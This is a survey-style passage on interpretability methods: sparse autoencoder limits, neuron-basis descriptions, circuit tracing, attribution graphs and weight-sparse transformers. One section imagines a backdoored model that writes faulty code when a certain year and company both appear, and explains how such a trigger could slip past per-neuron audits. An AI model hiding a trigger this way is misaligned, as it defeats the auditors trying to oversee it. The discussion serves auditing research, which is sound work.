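Researchers call the part of the activations that a dictionary fails to rebuild its "dark matter". If this were only a collection of rare features, larger dictionaries would gradually use it up. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. For a dictionary with D entries, the share of variance left unexplained is about

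0.186 + 2.708 · D^(−0.317).

| Entries | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31% |
| 1 million | 22% |
| 1 billion | 19% |

On this formula, no dictionary of the same kind would reach an error below 18.6%. The last row extrapolates far beyond the dictionaries in the study, and Shi and colleagues rightly stress that a fitted constant doesn't prove the error is irreducible. A different method might recover more. The reason for the constant is unsettled, but activations could contain a dense component that no short sum of directions can match. The penalty also makes autoencoders underestimate the strengths of the entries they find, which adds to the error.

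Curved features may also cause problems. Some models represent a quantity, such as the number of characters in a line of text, as a position along a curve in activation space. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on points from a circle. Larger autoencoders covered the circle with dozens of entries, each active on a short arc, rather than describing it with a few. Every extra entry lowered the loss slightly. An autoencoder may therefore lower its loss more by using its next entry for a common curved feature than for a rare feature it hasn't found yet.

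In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single very common curved feature took up most of the dictionary, so a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in real models. When their artificial features varied in intensity as well as position, the autoencoders stopped adding entries early, and real features may well vary in both ways too. But if the problem does occur in real models, counting a dictionary's live entries would greatly overestimate the number of features it captures.

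Unexplained variance is also a poor measure of how much a dictionary misses, because the parts of an activation that vary most aren't always the ones that affect behaviour. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues split the representation of a concept into two components. One was a sparse combination of directions to which the model's outputs are especially sensitive, and it held only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped this component for another concept's, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the much larger remainder. The experiment didn't test whether dictionaries capture the small component, but it shows that an unexplained 19% of variance could include almost nothing important or a great deal.

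### Testing dictionaries against known answers

The clearest test of whether an autoencoder recovers the right list is to run it on data for which the list is known. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, then trained dictionaries with exactly 3,200 entries. When all the directions were equally common, two popular types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, roughly the minimum that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a close match in the dictionary.

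A third type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, the share recovered ranged from 7% to 43% depending on the type. Real features aren't random directions, which could make them easier to find. But researchers working on a real model have no list of its true features to check against, so they can't tell whether a dictionary with good reconstruction has found nearly all of them or almost none.

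Board games allow a partial check on dictionaries from trained networks, because the position on the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) studied networks that had learned a good deal about the board position while training to predict chess moves. They tested how well they could recover the position from the dictionary's entries, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, while linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect one named property, scored 0.98. For a network with random parameters, the dictionary score was 0.01. The dictionaries therefore captured information that the networks had learned, but lost some of it.

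For language models, researchers have usually relied on automated scores to evaluate descriptions of catalogue entries. One language model describes an entry from examples of text that activate it, and a model then uses the description to predict where the entry is active. The score measures how accurate those predictions are. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and to copies whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers. In many settings, the trained and random models had similar scores. A random network hasn't learned anything, so a high score isn't enough to show that an entry describes something the model learned.

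One explanation is that language is already sparse. Most words are rare, and a random network largely preserves the differences between them, so an autoencoder can find an entry for a single word and a model can easily describe it. In support of this, Heap and colleagues found that entries in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while entries in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was also clearer in the smallest models. Their result discredits the average score as evidence that a catalogue is complete, but it doesn't show that the entries for trained models are meaningless.

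In a related control on trained models, Korznikov and colleagues kept parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. The resulting dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well on a test of editing facts. But they still had some trained parameters, and the result doesn't hold for every test. In an earlier test by Makelov and colleagues (2025), where GPT-2 must work out which person in a sentence receives something, dictionaries with frozen random directions were much worse for controlling the model's answer.

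### Whether the entries are useful

Simpler tools can outperform an incomplete dictionary. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks* that simple linear probes on the raw activations detected harmful intent in users' prompts better than classifiers built from dictionary entries, especially on kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

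According to Shi and colleagues, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers with scarce data, unbalanced data, mislabelled data and data that changed between training and testing. Ordinary methods did better on average in all four cases, although dictionaries did better on some individual datasets. Wu and colleagues (2025) also found dictionaries uncompetitive for steering models.

The best argument for a dictionary of features over a probe is that a probe can only look for something a person has already thought of. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude wrote that it had, though a model of this type can't do that. Among the active features, they noticed one for internal conflict. When they strengthened it, Claude wrote the word and added that it couldn't really forget it. They say they might not have predicted this feature. They also built probes from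 the same few examples, but they couldn't interpret the resulting directions and in most cases couldn't steer the model with them. Smith now also sees dictionaries as a tool for exploration, and says that people still find them valuable for debugging. This is a good reason to build a dictionary, but exploration doesn't require a complete list of features.

### The best dictionaries in 2026

No type of dictionary is clearly best. Matryoshka autoencoders led on five of SAEBench's eight measures at the largest size, and they do better on absorption, but they recovered only 0.03% in the test with 3,200 equally common directions. Some of SAEBench's measures are also unreliable. In a 2026 audit, Chanin built a dictionary out of 4,096 true directions with exactly the right strengths, and it scored below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on one SAEBench measure. Chanin recommended dropping that measure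 and one other.

The computing power required also remains an obstacle. Google DeepMind's open set of dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models took more than 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, and it still leaves a substantial share of the activations unexplained.

A newer approach divides up the model's parameters instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) split about 28 million parameters of a small language model into simple pieces that each read one direction and write another. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but only about 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use. The number in use hardly changed when they allowed half as many pieces or four times as many. In the dictionary-like methods they used for comparison, the number of entries in use grew with the size of the dictionary.

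If this stability holds in larger models, the length of the list would no longer depend on the analyst's choice, which would answer one of the main objections to feature catalogues. So far, the evidence comes from a model with 67 million parameters, and no outside group has checked it. The method is also supposed to guarantee that removing any combination of pieces marked as unimportant for a given input won't affect the output. When the researchers searched for exceptions, they found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically.

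## Neurons as a list that already exists

A model's neurons are part of the model itself, whereas the features in a dictionary depend on which autoencoder an analyst trains and how large it is. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Anyone with a copy of the model can record every neuron's activation without training a second model, and no part of the activations is left out. If someone could write a short, accurate description of every neuron, the list would be complete.

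A list of neurons would be complete only for the feed-forward layers, since attention heads work without these neurons. Researchers already know each neuron's exact formula, but a reader can't understand a formula with thousands of coefficients, so the list has to describe each neuron in a sentence. That sentence can leave out part of what the neuron does, whereas a dictionary can leave out entire features.

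### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A well-known problem case is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, that responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported that a car detector in the same network seemed to spread its signal across a group of dog neurons, which they took as a sign of superposition.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their small model on a 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, also in 2023, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

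Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list two more reasons why the field moved on from neurons. Representations seemed to change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, so no single neuron on the list would correspond to a fact.

### How a gated neuron works

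The neurons in Llama and Qwen models, like those in most current language models, are gated. Each one has three lists of parameters: a gate vector g, an "up" vector u and an output vector w. For an input x, the activation is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x),

where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)). This function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones close to zero. The neuron then adds a·w to the residual stream, the running total of all outputs so far, which later layers read.

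| g · x | u · x | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | Adds a lot of w |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | Subtracts a lot of w |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 | Almost none |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 | Almost none |

The gate mostly determines whether the neuron does anything, and the up vector determines the sign. A neuron can therefore have two strong states with opposite effects, and researchers often describe these "poles" separately. Because the vector w never changes, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector".

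One can describe a neuron by what makes it fire or by its effect on the model's output, and the two descriptions can be very different. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are unrelated, but the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in both cases. An earlier automated description, based on the texts that activate the neuron, doesn't mention John.

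### Circuits with a few hundred neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) argued that earlier comparisons with autoencoder features had been unfair to neurons, because they had often treated the coordinates of a feed-forward layer's output as the "neurons". In Llama 3.1 8B, that output has 4,096 coordinates, each a mixture of all 14,336 neurons in the layer. The nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, before this mixing, so there is more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful than output coordinates.

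They tested this on subject–verb agreement. Each example paired a sentence opening such as "The parents" with a version whose subject differed in number, such as "The parent". They measured how strongly the model preferred "are" to "is". Using 300 pairs per task, they estimated how much each neuron contributed to this preference and kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 new pairs by setting everything outside it to its average activation. If the model's preference survives, the circuit is faithful. They also removed the circuit and kept the rest, to check that the preference disappears.

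Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of layer outputs. They were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features until the researchers changed how they estimated each neuron's contribution. The usual method averages gradients at several points between the two inputs. The replacement, RelP, treats the model as linear around one input and needs only one pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both tests. (The same neuron at two positions in a sentence counts twice.)

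The second experiment used questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method picked out 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a group changed the model's top answer in five of the six cases. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital more than half the time.

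These results are good evidence that neurons can work as well as learned features do for tracing a known behaviour, but weaker evidence that neurons form a readable list. The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, leaving 234 others in the same circuit. They had also already excluded 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

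### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata withdrew the evidence that had helped persuade the field to abandon neurons. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in the question. The Information reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work (*The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*).

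Under the new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a sharp V shape that widens outwards. According to the Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), fox faces, flames and jets of water also activate it, while round shapes suppress it. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) explains that the dog neurons in the other example respond to objects that face the camera and have two symmetrical sides. Earlier tools generated artificial images that activated a neuron as strongly as possible. These images tended to drift towards dogs because InceptionV1's training data contained far more dogs than cars.

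Cammarata also blames the network's architecture. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer seemed interpretable, but 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons are interpretable in a version with modern architectural changes and the same size and training data.

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition: a neuron comes to detect new things by extending what it already detects. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron was mixing unrelated things.

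When a network has too few neurons, superposition predicts that unrelated things will share a neuron, while recursive generalization predicts that neurons will respond to broader categories. Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable but responded to broader categories. One responded to curves and rings in general, combining the roles of about ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

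This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons is enough to produce arbitrary mixtures, but it isn't a very hard test of superposition. Sharing dimensions works only when features are rarely active together, and curves appear in almost every photograph. With only ten neurons for such common features, keeping a few broad ones would be sensible under either theory. A layer that handles thousands of rare, specific features would be a better test.

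Cammarata gives rough figures from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. About nine in ten poles seem to do one main job, sometimes along with minor related ones. Another 7% do two related jobs, and researchers can't yet explain the other 2% to 4%. The models, the tools and the definition of "one job" have all changed since 2023, so the contrast with that year's 1.7% is less dramatic than it looks. Cammarata says the share depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as a single thing, and warns against taking any single score too seriously.

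Given enough freedom, a person can find something in common between almost any set of images or texts. The best safeguard is to test a neuron's description by using it to make predictions. In one test, an AI agent described a neuron, and a second agent, with no access to the neuron, used the description to write new text that should activate it and similar text that shouldn't. DeepTech深科技 reports that across 200 randomly chosen neurons, counting only descriptions the team could properly evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. So the descriptions are informative, but predictions based on them are still wrong for a fair number of new texts.

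### Mixed neurons without superposition

Refuting superposition in these examples wouldn't by itself make neurons good units. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts even when the network has no more features than neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features. One feature raises both neurons equally, and the other raises the first neuron and lowers the second. The features don't interfere because they are at right angles, but each neuron responds to both.

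There is some evidence of this kind of mixing in older networks. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, a 2025 paper on the image classifier AlexNet, found that neurons did worse than principal components, the directions that capture the most variation in the activations. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet's 2012 architecture is the problem, as with InceptionV1. That reply wouldn't apply to the 2024 language model Gemma-2-2B. The forum post *do we need sparsity afterall* found that most of Gemma's neurons were active on many inputs and hard to interpret, though these results are highly experimental.

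Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes that superposition is real but mostly happens in the residual stream. It is more necessary there because many neurons share few dimensions. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 458,752 neurons write into the same 4,096 dimensions. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. The argument applies to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need superposition. If the argument is right, neurons may still pick up some noise from the crowded residual stream they read, which would be one explanation for weak activations that doesn't require superposition in the neurons.

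### Modes

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supplied more of the measurements behind Goodfire's argument. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each feed-forward layer contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to a few of them.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations the model needs. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

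They then asked how many different roles each neuron has. For a given firing, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the result. They grouped similar traces into modes. Each mode is a computational role, so two texts with nothing obvious in common can belong to the same one. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

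Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, which the researchers tested in several ways:

- A judge model that saw only the description could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- A model used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values in place of a removed neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers considered repairable.
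- A model wrote new text from the description that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the easiest of these to reach. Most random text has nothing to do with Colorado, so even a rough description would score well. That description could still be a poor guide to when a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages where the neuron fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. In a million passages, the judge would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag about 50,000.

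The simulation test is much stronger because it checks how well a description can stand in for the neuron inside the model. But it covers only strong activations and replaces one neuron at a time. If descriptions replaced every neuron in every layer, the missing 27% would affect the inputs to later neurons, and errors could build up. A complete list of descriptions would have to pass a test like this, with every neuron replaced, before one could say that it accounts for the model's behaviour.

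### What neurons write

Shone and Dunlap studied neurons' outputs in work from a research fellowship at Anthropic. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change inside the model affects its output, to see which words a neuron's output vector promotes. They also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers to see what changed.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which addresses the concern that each layer uses its own code. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which partly agrees with the older view, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

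The 1% figure covers only a single moment, so a neuron that adds one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another could still pass. The John neuron passes because it adds the same word in both contexts. Under Goodfire's definition, it might have two modes, since different neurons presumably drive it in each context. Both answers are valid, but the studies' percentages measure different things and can't be combined.

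Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that the lens averages over many positions in text, some so noisy that they corrupt the result. They have since built a version that discards most of those noisy positions.

### What a small rise in loss can hide

The pruned model's 2.9% rise in average loss could hide the disappearance of a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, because the average covers an enormous number of ordinary tokens. Suppose the original loss is 2.0, so the rise is 0.058. If removing weak activations ruins a behaviour that involves one token in 10,000, cutting the probability of the right token from 90% to 0.004%, the loss on those tokens rises by 10 but the average rises by only 0.001. That is about one sixtieth of the rise that Tigges and colleagues accepted.

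Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made the related complaint that an autoencoder's reconstruction might miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. Bushnaq proposed asking instead how much less computing power would train a model with the same loss. Leo Gao agreed, while Neel Nanda noted that converting loss to computing power is difficult in practice. Suppose, for example, that 1.7 of the original loss of 2.0 is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable, and that each doubling of computing power removes 10% of the rest. A loss of 2.058 would then match a model trained with about a third of the computing power.

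*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the pruning test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose, because larger models have so many more of them.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
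|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The most important objection to the claim that neurons are already sparse is that a full account would still be very long. At one line per neuron and 50 lines per page, explaining how the largest Gemma 3 model predicts a single token would take more than 5,700 pages. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because they studied one narrow preference, such as "are" over "is", and held everything else at its average.

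The group also found that Goodfire's count leaves out the "shared expert", a set of neurons that processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer reduces the share needed to 12%. Either way, the model keeps only a minority of its active neurons, so the correction weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

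The group also found that in two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm, instead of the router, sorted the tokens. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models seems to come from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

### Weak activations

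If many weak activations add vectors in random directions, the vectors largely cancel. For example, 3,776 vectors of length 0.01 would typically sum to a vector of length about 0.6. If they all pointed the same way, the sum would have length about 38, far more than a single strong neuron contributes. The small average rise in loss suggests that they mostly don't point the same way on ordinary text, but it doesn't rule out exceptions.

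The marketing firm Dejan may have found a case of weak neurons working together. In one layer of a language model, it removed each of the 6,144 neurons in turn, and the model's answer to one question never changed. It then removed the 1,000 neurons that fired most strongly on the prompt, and the answer still didn't change. Dejan concludes that thousands of weakly firing neurons store the fact redundantly. The evidence is thin, because the experiment tested one fact in one model and other layers might have compensated for the loss, but it does show that an answer doesn't always depend on the neurons that fire most strongly.

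Descriptions are also least reliable for weak activations. Tigges and colleagues report that the stronger an activation is, the more precisely they can describe it and the more the model depends on it. Cammarata argues that weak activations are mostly related to strong ones. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated activations occurred where "boat" was about to come next, which the analysis tool missed because it looked only at earlier words. This account is reasonable for the neurons Cammarata has examined, but an auditor would need to know how often it fails.

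### Text that nobody sampled

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that a description of how neurons behave on familiar text may say little about unfamiliar text, which is where safety researchers most need help. The post asks what was in Goodfire's dataset and suggests harder material, including random gibberish, system prompts, jailbreaks, odd tokens that make models malfunction, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt.

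Goodfire's text-writing test is a partial answer, because it shows that descriptions can predict strong firings on text that isn't in the corpus. But the test only uses text written from the description, so while it can confirm that a Colorado neuron fires on new text about Colorado, it can't reveal that the neuron also fires on some string of nonsense. Even ten billion tokens is a small sample for finding such rare modes. If a mode appears on average once in 100 billion tokens, the chance of seeing it in that sample is about 10%.

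Output descriptions are more reliable here because a neuron can only add or subtract its fixed vector w, whatever input opens its gate. An analyst who understands w therefore knows something about the neuron on every possible input, including undiscovered triggers. This is an advantage over descriptions based on sampled activations, and Shone and Dunlap use it to look for hidden behaviour in finetuned models. But understanding w isn't enough to predict what the model will do, because later layers could respond to the same vector differently in an unusual context, and the lens that translates w into words is itself an average over sampled text.

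### Descriptions of combinations

Even perfect descriptions of all 458,752 neurons wouldn't explain what they do together. They form about 100 billion pairs, and even more groups of three or more. Suppose someone trains a model to write faulty code when a prompt mentions both a certain year and a certain company. The list might include a neuron for the year and another for the company, each with an accurate and harmless description. A careful reader might notice a third neuron that fires only when both appear. But if the two neurons each push slightly towards faulty code, and only their combined push is enough to produce it, no entry on the list describes the rule.

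Arora and colleagues' results suggest how much of the explanation is in the connections. About 200 neurons were enough for subject–verb agreement when all the connections among them stayed in place. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and also removed connections, they needed about 100,000 connections to get faithfulness above 80%. Cammarata expects this work to get easier as it goes on, because each neuron understood gives clues about its neighbours. The Goodfire team has already had AI agents examine up to 100,000 attribution graphs, each for a single example.

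## Circuits in language models and models trained to have small ones

A list of neurons or features doesn't show how they combine. A circuit includes the connections between them, so a set of circuits covering every task a model can do would come closer to describing the model's decision logic. Researchers have traced circuits in ordinary language models and have also trained models whose circuits are small enough to draw on one page.

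### How researchers test a circuit

Researchers usually test whether a circuit is sufficient and necessary, as Arora and colleagues did. The circuit is sufficient if the model can still do the task with everything outside the circuit frozen at its average activation, and necessary if removing only the circuit makes the model fail.

Backup parts can make the test of necessity miss parts that matter. Suppose parts A and B each add 5 to the score for the right answer, and the model answers correctly whenever that score is above 3. Removing either part alone doesn't change the answer, because the other is enough. An analyst has to remove both to see that they matter. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, report that mechanisms often work in parallel, and warn that one can be important even if the model could do without it. Parallel mechanisms are also one reason a tiny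 network can have many sufficient circuits.

The sufficiency test can fail when parts cancel each other, as the paired components do in Hadad and colleagues' toy network. A search for the smallest circuit will drop both parts, even though removing either one alone would change the output. The remedy for backups and cancellation is to remove parts in many combinations. A language model has too many combinations to try them all, so one can only try random ones or search for the most damaging ones.

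### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing the circuit behind a single output. Ameisen and colleagues describe it roughly as follows:

1. Train a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. This "cross-layer transcoder" resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the layers will output. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and can write to that layer's output and all later ones.
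2. Run the original model on one prompt. Record where its attention heads look, and record the gap between the real output of each layer and the replacement's version. Add these gaps back in as "error nodes".
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With attention held fixed, this is the earlier feature's activation times a constant weight, and a feature's input is the sum of all the contributions it receives.
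4. Prune the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output.

Without the error nodes, the replacement is a fairly rough copy. For an 18-layer test model, a transcoder with ten million features predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts excluded any that the original got wrong or predicted with very high confidence. Adding the error nodes makes the match exact on the chosen prompt, but this is true by construction, as it was for the full list of Harsanyi interactions, so it isn't evidence that the graph is right. A better indication is how much of the influence on the output starts at the error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. In one representative graph, the researchers could trace 61% of the influence back to the words of the prompt.

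Pruning is necessary because even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The table shows how pruning changed the graph for a prompt in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
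| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The default setting keeps 55 nodes. The researchers then group similar features by hand to get a diagram that a person can follow.

In the graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, one path estimates the sum while another computes that 6 + 9 ends in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. This fits the two-path account, because the tens digit stayed the same and 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91. The account predicts an answer ending in 2, because 6 + 6 = 12, so it is broadly right but incomplete.

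In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to many kinds of behaviour in the same model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say even those examples capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

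Some of the failures are systematic. The method holds attention fixed, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. On a scrambled request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. An auditor would probably most want a graph to work on unusual text like this.

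Each graph also covers only one output token on one prompt, and merging graphs into something more general isn't easy. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even more specific features. Arithmetic was easier because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. Most of the connections among these features made sense. Even so, the smaller 18-layer model had 2,931 features that were prominent on this one task.

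A graph can also misrepresent the original model even when it describes the replacement accurately. When the researchers changed a feature in both models, the effects one layer later were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over subsequent layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can happen in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same answers. The best protection is to intervene in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones while Claude answered the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, at least for this prompt.

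### Training a model to have small circuits

Another option is to train a model that is easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with models that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Over roughly the first half of training, they gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, reaching about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

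The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. Examples include closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it and remembering whether a variable is a set or a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 with everything else frozen at its average. That loss corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those from a dense model (one with ordinary nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well overall. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed both of the usual tests.

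The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The sign of that signal determines which mark the model writes.

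Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. This average falls as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists. It did, even with nothing removed, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction is much better evidence that they understood the circuit than its ability to reproduce the outputs used to find it.

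Even this description is incomplete. Its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers omitted another 59 channels and neurons with 1,217 connections. They picked three simple-looking tasks from the 20 and spent about a day interpreting the circuit for each. In the post announcing the paper, leogao (2025) calls the circuits "global rather than datapoint dependent". Each circuit covers every prompt in its task, so it is more general than an attribution graph. But some of the circuits' nodes do other things outside the task, and the 20 tasks are a tiny part of what even these models can do.

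The main drawback is that sparse models need much more computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running one takes 100 to 1,000 times as much as a dense model of the same ability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models. At a given total size, making the weights sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Increasing the total size improves this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

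This was still a problem a year later, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November. The models in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) are among the largest weight-sparse models in published circuit work. They predict steps in computer-checked proofs and have about 416 million parameters in total. In the sparsest version, 90% of the weights are zero, which leaves roughly 42 million nonzero weights. This version is still far denser than Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

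There has been more progress on interpreting individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model. The paper also counts zeros as interpretable. This is fair, since a zero does nothing, but it means that a high overall percentage is weak evidence that the nonzero weights are interpretable.

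This would help with existing models only if their circuits were similar. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to link a sparse model to a dense one using "bridges", small networks that translate between the two models' activations before each layer. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together so that a calculation started in one model and finished in the other would give roughly the dense model's output.

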